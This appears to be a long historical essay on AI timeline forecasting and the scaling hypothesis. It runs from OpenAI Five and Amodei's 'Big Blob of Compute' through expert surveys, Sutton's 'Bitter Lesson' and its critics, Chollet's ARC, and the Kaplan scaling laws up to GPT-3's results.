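People at OpenAI also supplied much knowledge about the game. The system could use only 17 of the 117 characters, although Altman had told Musk four months earlier that the final match would be unrestricted. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy, and the network received numbers describing the game instead of the picture on the screen. It earned rewards for winning and for useful steps such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues found that the rewards for these steps were important for training. They chose many other details without testing alternatives, because each experiment was so expensive.

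OpenAI Five is therefore good evidence that a simple algorithm, given enough compute and some help, could handle a much longer and less predictable task than most researchers had tried. It can't explain why OpenAI changed its plans in 2017, since it came two years later. When the plans changed, the founders had seen a program for the simplified game keep improving as they added computers.

### The Big Blob of Compute

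Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, formed a more general view from similar experiences. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he traced this view to 2014, when Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu asked him to build the best speech recognition system he could. Amodei was new to the field and tried the simplest things first, such as adding layers, training for longer and using more data. The results improved very consistently. He assumed this was peculiar to speech until he met Sutskever, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn". Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in other tasks, including Dota and robotics.

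He set out this view in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he recalled its claim that clever techniques matter little and that only a few things matter much. He thought he had listed seven:

1. The amount of computing power.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data and how broad a range it covers.
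4. How long training lasts.
5. An objective that can "scale to the moon", meaning a goal on which a network can keep improving almost indefinitely. Predicting the next word of a text is one, and so is winning a reward in reinforcement learning.
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a reasonable range.
7. Conditioning, a related matter of keeping the calculation numerically stable, so that training does not break down as networks grow.

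Amodei described the document from memory, and he mentioned the last two items together. He dated it to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out. OpenAI released GPT-1, the first of the language models that led to GPT-3, in June 2018, so the document may be a year newer than he remembered. Either way, it came before Rich Sutton's better-known essay "The Bitter Lesson". Amodei said in 2026 that he still held the same hypothesis.

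The list is less extreme than its title, because finding an objective that works at any scale can take a major discovery, and so can keeping a very large network stable. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since anyone who sees a network stop improving can blame narrow data or poor conditioning. It does not specify how much computing power AGI would need, so nobody could have calculated an arrival date from it.

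Amodei told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw language models improve with scale in 2019, he gave the idea about a 50% chance of being right, which he thought was far higher than anyone else's estimate.

### DeepMind's approach

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen contrasts OpenAI with DeepMind, which supposedly held the weak scaling hypothesis, and guesses that DeepMind would need another decade or two to find the missing pieces. On this account, DeepMind took ideas from neuroscience, tested them on sets of small games, and spent heavily on computing power only after someone had found a design worth enlarging, as with AlphaZero. Google's funding allowed DeepMind to be patient. OpenAI had no such backer and had to bet on an approach its rivals doubted.

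This is an outsider's reading from 2020. Branwen inferred it mainly from what DeepMind published and from how researchers talked about scaling on Twitter, and qualified it with "as far as I can tell". Legg's 2009 post supports it, but Legg wrote the post before DeepMind existed.

The contrast also fits 2020 better than 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, more than twice as much as OpenAI Five, so DeepMind was willing to use large computers. Sutskever's July 2017 list of missing ideas could have come from DeepMind. At that point the two laboratories differed mainly in how soon they expected to find those ideas and how much of their future they had committed to hardware.

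### Error as a power law

While OpenAI was planning its data centre, researchers at Baidu measured the kind of pattern Amodei had noticed there. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Joel Hestness and colleagues took good existing networks for several tasks and trained them on increasing portions of each dataset, each about twice the size of the one before. The smallest portion was often a thousandth of the whole. For each portion, they searched for the network size that worked best. The experiments ran on many graphics chips and would have taken a single chip about 50 years.

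In every task, error followed a power law:

error = α × (amount of training data)^β

The constant α depends on the problem and the network. The exponent β is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster error falls. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes of a graph go up in multiples of ten. These are the exponents, with the improvements they imply:

| Task | Exponent β | Fall in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
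|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Classifying images, one guess | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Classifying images, five guesses | −0.488 | 67% | 4 times |

Researchers measure error differently in different tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The largest figures in the last column are also far beyond the amounts of data that Hestness and colleagues tested. They expected every curve to flatten eventually, because some errors are unavoidable. For example, a sentence can continue in several sensible ways, and no network can always guess which one the writer chose. Curves were also flat when data was scarce. Networks trained on fewer than about 25 images of each kind of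 object did little better than guess.

Existing theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, so real networks improved much more slowly with added data than expected, and language networks improved the most slowly. The best network for predicting words also had to grow about fivefold for every tenfold increase in data, so cutting the error by 14% required about 50 times as much compute.

Better designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent. Two different types of network for predicting words had almost identical exponents. In the character experiments, a better training algorithm lowered error by about 5% at every size, about as much as training on 1.7 times as much data would have. If this held for all improvements, a laboratory could match any new idea by using more data, and a forecaster could count each idea as an equivalent increase in scale. But Hestness and colleagues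 had tried only a few designs, and a very different one might have had a steeper curve.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) notes that other groups had also found power laws and calls the pattern in Baidu's experiments strikingly consistent. This regularity gave forecasters part of what Muehlhauser had asked for in 2013, a measure that changes predictably enough to extrapolate. But every curve described one network doing one task, and nobody knew what level of error at predicting words would amount to general intelligence.

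### "AI and Compute"

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", in which Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the number of operations used to train well-known systems. They either counted the operations in a network directly or multiplied the chips' speed by the training time and by the share of that speed that programs usually achieve. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

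Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is roughly tenfold growth each year. OpenAI's original post gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would have produced only a 12-fold increase. Most of the growth came from laboratories paying to use more chips at once. In a later addendum, OpenAI found that compute had doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

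The sample consisted of famous systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, so it represents the most compute-intensive research, not the field as a whole. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the transformer, the network design later used in GPT-3 and the period's most useful new idea for scaling. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero.

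### Whether anyone could afford the trend

OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2018 had cost less than $10 million to buy. Because the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware, OpenAI thought the growth in computing power used for training could last several more years before cost eventually ended it. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called this growth "astoundingly fast" and examined what would happen if it continued.

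Over the next few years, some people interested in AGI forecasts became more pessimistic. They reasoned that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, a single training run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025. Nobody would pay that, so the trend had to end by then. Unless AGI arrived first, they expected progress to stall and a new "AI winter", a period of little funding or interest, to follow.

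The arithmetic is sound. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018, compute grew tenfold a year, and a dollar bought 40% more computing power each year, the cost would rise about sevenfold a year and reach $1 trillion in 2024. The last step is weaker, because laboratories that can no longer increase their compute tenfold a year may still increase it threefold, and better algorithms would continue to help. In its addendum, OpenAI also found that earlier AI winters had little effect on the compute used for training.

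Anyone who accepted the argument had reason to believe in scaling and still expect a long wait. AGI would come either within about seven years, while compute was growing quickly, or probably much later. Such a forecast has two separate peaks, so it covers a wider range of dates than either possibility alone.

But growth was already slowing. In May 2020 the largest network was GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced about a 550-fold increase. Later measurements for 2012 to mid-2021 gave a doubling time of about six months, or a little under fourfold growth a year. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from a real slowdown after 2018 and how much from which systems were measured.

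If compute grows more slowly, any given amount becomes available later, but the trend can also last longer. With the same invented prices and a doubling every 6.2 months, the cost of a training run would reach $1 trillion in about 2030 instead of 2024. That run would also use about seven times as much compute as the 2024 one, because chips would have had six more years to become cheaper.

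## Forecasters and critics outside the laboratories, 2015 to 2019

In 2015 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was considering whether to fund work on the risks of advanced AI. To decide, it needed to know whether such AI might arrive within decades. Unlike the laboratories, it had no spending on data centres to justify. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved there from MIRI, reviewed the evidence.

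### Muehlhauser's 70% interval

Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, answered the question in his title with "Very little". He used Müller and Bostrom's milestone, AI as good as a typical person at most professions, and suggested a stricter version. A machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after no more than six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. His 70% interval for the time until AI reached the milestone was 10 to 120 years. He called even this estimate unstable, because he might easily say 15 to 90 years if asked again.

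The far end of Muehlhauser's interval was 12 times as far away as the near end. For the median answers of the most-cited AI researchers, the ratio was only about five, even though those answers marked out an 80% interval, which should be wider than his. He was therefore much less sure than a typical respondent. He was confident that the milestone would not arrive within ten years, partly because AI still lacked many abilities, and he was right.

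He gave very little weight to the hardware forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil. By one calculation, computing power equal to a brain's already cost about $3 an hour. Another implied that AI would compete with a person earning $100 an hour somewhere between 2027 and 2055. Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the obstacle, and every allowance he had seen for the difficulty of software was a guess. The hardware forecasts agreed with the surveys, but he suspected that this was because many respondents had read Moravec and Kurzweil.

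He also noticed that the median forecast had moved about one year later each year. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because an earlier date seems too soon and a later one seems overconfident. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, had likewise looked for the reasoning behind published forecasts, found little, and guessed that most were close to gut reactions.

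Muehlhauser sometimes persuaded people that they were wrong about a particular point, such as how to extrapolate from decades when the field had little money. They rarely changed their forecast dates as a result, so those dates had probably not depended on that point. He thought this might be true of his own forecast too. If forecasts did not depend on such points, even a relevant new experimental result was unlikely to change many of them.

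### Karnofsky's 10% by 2036

Seven months later Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of a different milestone, transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI would not need every human ability. It would qualify if it could do the work of scientists in developing one revolutionary technology, or do the majority of existing jobs at similar cost. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

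Karnofsky based this number mainly on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and only slightly on surveys and hardware trends. The discussions were about how many different algorithms intelligence requires. Progress will be slow if reading scientific papers, choosing good questions and designing experiments each need a separate algorithm, but if a few algorithms can handle all of them, one discovery could bring rapid progress almost everywhere. Karnofsky thought deep learning's spread from images to speech, Go and Atari games made the second possibility more plausible. He believed that one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality might be enough.

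The three advisers and three other researchers also listed the kinds of reasoning that machines could not yet do. None clearly required decades of trial and error to achieve, and several might have the same solution. Karnofsky acknowledged that the group might have overlooked many problems.

His estimate, like the invented example in the first section, is based on the discoveries still missing, but his list is shorter. If discoveries arrive at random, one every 15 years on average, there is a 74% chance of at least one within 20 years and a 15% chance of at least three. The chance of at least ten is around one in a million. A forecaster who believes that only a few ideas are missing can therefore reach 10% without believing the strong scaling hypothesis.

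Karnofsky had some ties to the laboratories. Amodei had already seen speech recognition improve with scale at Baidu and would soon join OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. But not everyone who had seen scale work expected AGI soon. Andrew Ng, who had hired Amodei at Baidu and helped run Google's experiment with YouTube images, said that AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands".

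### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both wanted better surveys, and the next one was much larger. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey defined HLMI as covering every task, as the group's later surveys did. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years. For the automation of all occupations, it gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years.

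AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the simple medians for respondents who named a year for each probability:

| Milestone | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace truck drivers | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Machines can replace surgeons | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Machines can replace AI researchers | 25 | 50 | 100 |
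| Machines can replace one of the last occupations left | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Machines can replace every occupation | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 |

These answers contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can also do every job. HLMI therefore cannot come before machines can replace every occupation, yet respondents expected it 50 years sooner. They even expected it ten years before machines could replace AI researchers. There was a similar gap among other respondents, who gave probabilities for fixed dates. Their median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for automating every occupation.

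Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. The order of the questions probably explains it. People in the occupations group first considered four particular jobs, then named one they expected to be among the last automated, and only then gave a date for all occupations. By then they had a very hard job in mind. People in the other group answered about HLMI directly and may have pictured a clever machine in general. The detailed questions probably made people think harder, but may also have focused them on an extreme case, so it isn't clear which date is the better forecast.

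Other results suggest that the dates did not come mainly from technical knowledge. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years for HLMI, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 74. Seniority and number of citations did not predict respondents' forecasts. More than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with a typical AI researcher about the date, although forecasts varied widely.

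The respondents did value computing power. Grace and colleagues asked small groups of them, between 59 and 71 people each, how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade under different conditions:

| Imagined change | Median reduction in progress |
|---|---|
| Computing became 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 50% |
| Algorithms improved half as much | 50% |
| Half as much effort went into larger and better datasets | 40% |
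| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much effort by researchers | 30% |

On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold fall in price is about half of a twentyfold fall, so these researchers gave hardware about as much credit as algorithms. Some AGI-09 participants, by contrast, had thought that $100 billion a year would hardly matter. Most of these respondents apparently believed both that compute had driven a decade of progress and that AGI was still far away.

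### Later dates than in 2012 and 2013

When asked in the same form as in earlier surveys, the median respondent gave 2057 as the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving. This was later than the medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which were 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the most-cited researchers, even though AlexNet and AlphaGo had since appeared. Respondents had noticed the recent progress. Their median career was six years long, and 67% said the field had moved faster in the second half of their careers, while only 10% said the first half.

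Grace and colleagues had defined HLMI more strictly, which should produce later dates. But a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh shows that the definition can't be the whole explanation. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh kept Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, and he expected recent successes in deep learning to bring forecasts forward. The medians were still 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Walsh also polled readers of an article about a poker program, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports their forecast as 2039.

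The difference may be due to who answered. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from AGI conferences, but none of the groups in the later surveys did. The most-cited researchers are a fairer comparison, and they expected a wait of about 38 years in 2012–13, compared with about 40 years in the 2016 survey. That matches the pattern Muehlhauser had noticed, in which the predicted date gets later by about a year each year.

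In another survey, in late 2019, machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do "every or almost every" human task by 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports no significant difference from the 2016 survey. A small group who had answered both surveys moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, which could easily be chance. They expected several nearer milestones sooner than before. As late as 2019, ordinary researchers had seen seven years of results from larger networks but did not expect AGI any sooner.

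Some of the 2016 respondents' forecasts were too late and others were too early. They expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. DeepSeek's model did so after nine, scoring 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best human score was 90. Respondents expected publishable mathematical research to take 43 years, but AI was producing it by 2026. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years, but no robot could do this in 2022.

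### Christiano's case for preparing

Paul Christiano, who studied how to make AI do what people want, was less interested in the most likely date. In November 2016, shortly before he joined OpenAI, he wrote about "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought researchers could already write down a program that might work with enough computing power and a lot of tuning.

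Christiano put the probability of this at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and thought that over 30 years of research, learning algorithms had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of thought. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of it arriving within 10 to 20 years.

He argued that even a modest probability was a strong reason to prepare. Researchers knew how to train a system to maximise something measurable, such as profit, but not how to train it to pursue what people want. If AGI needed no new ideas, waiting for it would teach them little about this problem. He also guessed that an hour of work on the problem would be perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. If the early arrival has a 10% chance, it contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected value of the work and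 the later arrival contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so more than half the value comes from the early case, even though AI will probably arrive later.

Christiano's argument requires only that the strong scaling hypothesis be plausible. A person could accept the argument and still keep a median forecast of 2060 for AGI, so the growth of interest in AI safety after 2016 is poor evidence that forecasts had changed.

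### No fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against waiting for agreement that AGI was near, because he expected no such agreement before AGI existed. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave, and he thought there would be no equivalent signal for AGI.

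Yudkowsky's argument rests partly on history. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Both men were leaders in their fields, and less expert people would have known even less. However, Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were so wrong, and he did not count how often experts have said "50 years" and been right or too optimistic. His examples show that when experts can't see how to build something, that is only weak evidence that it is far off, but they are not evidence that it will arrive soon.

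He also doubted that confident sceptics had any model of progress. At a conference where several well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said that a robot could not put away dishes without breaking them. The other said that programs, which then scored 50 to 60% on Winograd schemas, would not reach 80 or 90%. These schemas test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The Winograd prediction held for the two years, but by the end of 2019 a language model with additional training had reached 90%.

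The survey by Grace and colleagues produced two dates, decades apart, for nearly the same event. Yudkowsky thought people give answers like these when nobody can make the estimate. Because of AlphaGo, he came to think he had underestimated how far existing methods would go toward generality and how easily a lot of computing power could match the brain's learning ability.

His main prediction has held so far, since people disagree even about whether current systems already count as AGI. But he also expected that people would be embarrassed to say AGI was 15 years away until shortly before it arrived. In 2009 Shane Legg knew colleagues who hid such views because they feared seeming like cranks, but by 2023 public forecasts of AGI in five or ten years were common. Nobody can know whether that change came shortly before AGI until AGI arrives.

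### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

By 2019 the argument had turned to what AGI would require. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known case for computing power in a two-page essay. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued as follows:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so a method that can use more of it will soon have far more.
2. Researchers nevertheless build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, because this helps in the short term and is satisfying.
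3. In the long run such programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning on a much larger scale.
5. Researchers should therefore build in only general methods for finding and representing the world's complexity, and leave the contents to the machine.

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" drew its evidence from four fields. In chess, a program using deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, after most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods in the 1970s beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges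 and shapes.

This is good evidence that general methods which can use more compute tend to beat hand-built knowledge. The strong scaling hypothesis depends on a different claim, that general methods *already known* will reach general intelligence. A method can outperform every alternative tried so far and still fall short of AGI.

Sutton's own examples also include new methods. The search that worked for chess did not work for Go, despite two decades of faster computers, until researchers combined it with deep networks and self-play. The statistical models that worked for speech recognition in the 1970s were general and could use more computing power, but deep learning still replaced them. Sutton wrote that computation arrived "and a means was found to put it to good use". Under the weak scaling hypothesis, finding such a method takes an unknown number of years.

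The essay gives forecasters a reason to shorten the list of discoveries that AGI still requires. If Sutton is right, researchers don't have to work out how people represent space, objects or other minds and then program it in. The remaining task is to find better learning algorithms. Sutton did not estimate how long that would take or when AGI would arrive.

### Brooks and Welling on hidden human knowledge

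Six days later, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had merely moved their ingenuity elsewhere. *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2022) reports that one of his examples was the convolutional network, whose designers had built in assumptions about images. Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few notions that modern computer vision still used. Brooks thought that every success so far had needed a great deal of human ingenuity, and that researchers should count everything a method requires, including human design work, as well as its carbon emissions.

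Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, replied in April that the answer depends on how much data is available. He relied on a standard result in statistics:

expected error = bias² + variance + unavoidable error

Bias is error from wrong assumptions, and variance is error from learning quirks of the particular training examples. Built-in assumptions reduce variance but may add bias. More data also reduces variance, so with enough of it the assumptions are no longer worth the bias they may add. There is enough data for Go because a computer can generate as many games as needed. Driving data is more limited because dangerous situations are rare and varied, and Welling thought human knowledge would have to fill such gaps.

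Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, collected similar objections from scientists. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, said that some problems in the physics of quarks were almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but became solvable once researchers built in the symmetries of the equations. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and cited protein folding as another success for domain knowledge.

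Later results fit Welling's account well. In 2020 Google researchers used a transformer instead of a convolutional network for image recognition. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, and better when trained on 300 million. Brooks was right that convolution was human knowledge, but enough data could replace it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had components designed to handle rotations of a protein. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 dropped them and learned from randomly rotated examples instead.

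Language models are the most successful product of scaling, but they are not clearly an example of Sutton's lesson, because their data consists of human knowledge. Sutton said in 2025 that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" (quoted in Rogers, 2026).

Brooks had also published dated predictions in January 2018, including that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later counted large language models as fulfilling this prediction in 2023. But these models are themselves deep learning, so the prediction failed as a test of the scaling hypothesis.

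### Marcus's ten objections

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argued that deep learning was not enough for general intelligence. He listed ten weaknesses, including that it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent nested structure such as clauses within a sentence, did not distinguish correlation from causation, and gave answers that nobody could fully trust. He thought its progress might soon stall. He wanted researchers to keep using it, but believed that AGI would also need other techniques, especially programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

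In one experiment that Marcus cited, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions. The networks learned "walk", "walk twice", "run twice" and many similar commands, but saw "jump" only by itself. When tested on "jump twice" and other new combinations, they got about 1% right, while a person who knows the word "twice" has no difficulty. Marcus took this as evidence that networks don't learn general rules.

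In 2022 Google researchers gave the same kind of task to a large language model, a neural network with no added symbolic components. Given 14 worked examples and prompted to break each command into parts, the model got at least 99% right, which overturned the specific objection. Marcus also named school science exams as a challenge that would require real inference. In 2019 a system built largely on language models scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's science test for 13- and 14-year-olds.

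His forecast that progress would hit a wall was wrong for at least the next several years. His complaint about trust has held up much better, since language models still produce confident false statements. He was half right about data, because a large model can learn a new task from a few examples, but only after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of years.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

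François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a widely used deep-learning library, thought that the whole debate measured the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights that he gave to different tasks and skill levels, his formula is roughly:

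intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

According to a note in the survey by Grace and colleagues, AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games of Go against itself when it beat Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo therefore had about 2,000 times his experience. Respondents to the survey thought it would be nearly 18 years before AI could beat the best players after playing only as many games as a person does.

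By Chollet's measure, scaling up data can make a system more skilful without making it more intelligent. Much of his disagreement with believers in scaling is therefore about definitions. Machines that could do every job after training on the whole internet would meet Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI, whether or not they had learned efficiently. The two sides disagree about facts only for jobs that keep presenting situations no training data covers, where Chollet expected a merely skilful system to fail.

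Chollet designed a test for this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three or so. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The puzzles need only knowledge that young children have, such as counting and the idea of an object. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising examples should not help. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the test.

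That judgement held for five years. In a 2020 contest the best program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, mainly by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 solved none when given the puzzles directly, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, solved 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, whose training had included some of the public ARC puzzles, solved 76%, or 88% with about 172 times as much computing power per puzzle. A neural network had passed the test that Chollet thought deep learning could not approach. Years of larger pretraining had barely raised the score, and the large gain came after OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering.

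## Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

The large networks of the early 2010s each did one job, which left open whether a single network could learn many. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text on web pages, but it could also answer questions, summarise articles and translate a little between French and English. It did most of these badly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it got only 4% right on a set of questions people had typed into Google. Nobody knew how much better a far larger version would do.

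### Power laws for size, data and compute

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They trained many transformers, the type of network used in GPT-2, and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen.

They measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 2.30 when *p* is 10%. The overall loss is the average over many tokens.

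Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

| Quantity | Fitted loss | Fall in loss from 10 times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
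| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

Baidu's researchers had found power laws for data in 2017. The new measurements covered eight orders of magnitude of compute and also yielded a law for compute itself, the quantity forecasters usually project.

The proportions of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more, since the LSTM, an older design, matched the transformer on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. So a laboratory could gain a lot just by enlarging the transformer, but those gains depended on a design that had already been invented.

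Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that, for every tenfold increase in compute, developers make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. They favored larger models even though, in their own table, extra data lowers the loss faster than extra parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model also needs fewer tokens to reach any given loss.

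The scaling laws could not hold forever, because if training data grew as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that the two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, but warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that a model at that point might have learned everything that text can reliably teach. GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of that estimate.

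### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had almost the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, so comparing them isolated the effect of size better than most earlier experiments had.

They wanted to know whether a model could pick up a task from a few examples. To get a translation, for instance, a user writes several English sentences, each followed by its French version, then adds a new English sentence and lets the model continue. The model's parameters don't change. Earlier systems had usually needed further training on thousands of examples for each task. These are some of GPT-3's scores:

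| Task | Best earlier system | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions | 68.0% | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 68.0% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Answering questions typed into Google | 44.5% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| Choosing the best ending for a story or instructions | 85.6% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
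| Removing random symbols inserted into a word | – | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Reversing the letters of a word | – | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3 beat the earlier systems on the first two tasks, even though researchers had trained most of those systems specifically for the task. But it did little better than chance at deciding whether one sentence implies another.

Shortly before GPT-3, doubling model size had raised the record on the last-word test by only 1.5 percentage points, and some researchers had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3, ten times larger than the previous record holder, beat the record by 8 points without examples in its prompt and by 18 points with them.

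Arithmetic improved most abruptly as the models grew. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% of anything harder. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 4,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 19. Some of GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggest that it was calculating rather than recalling memorized answers.

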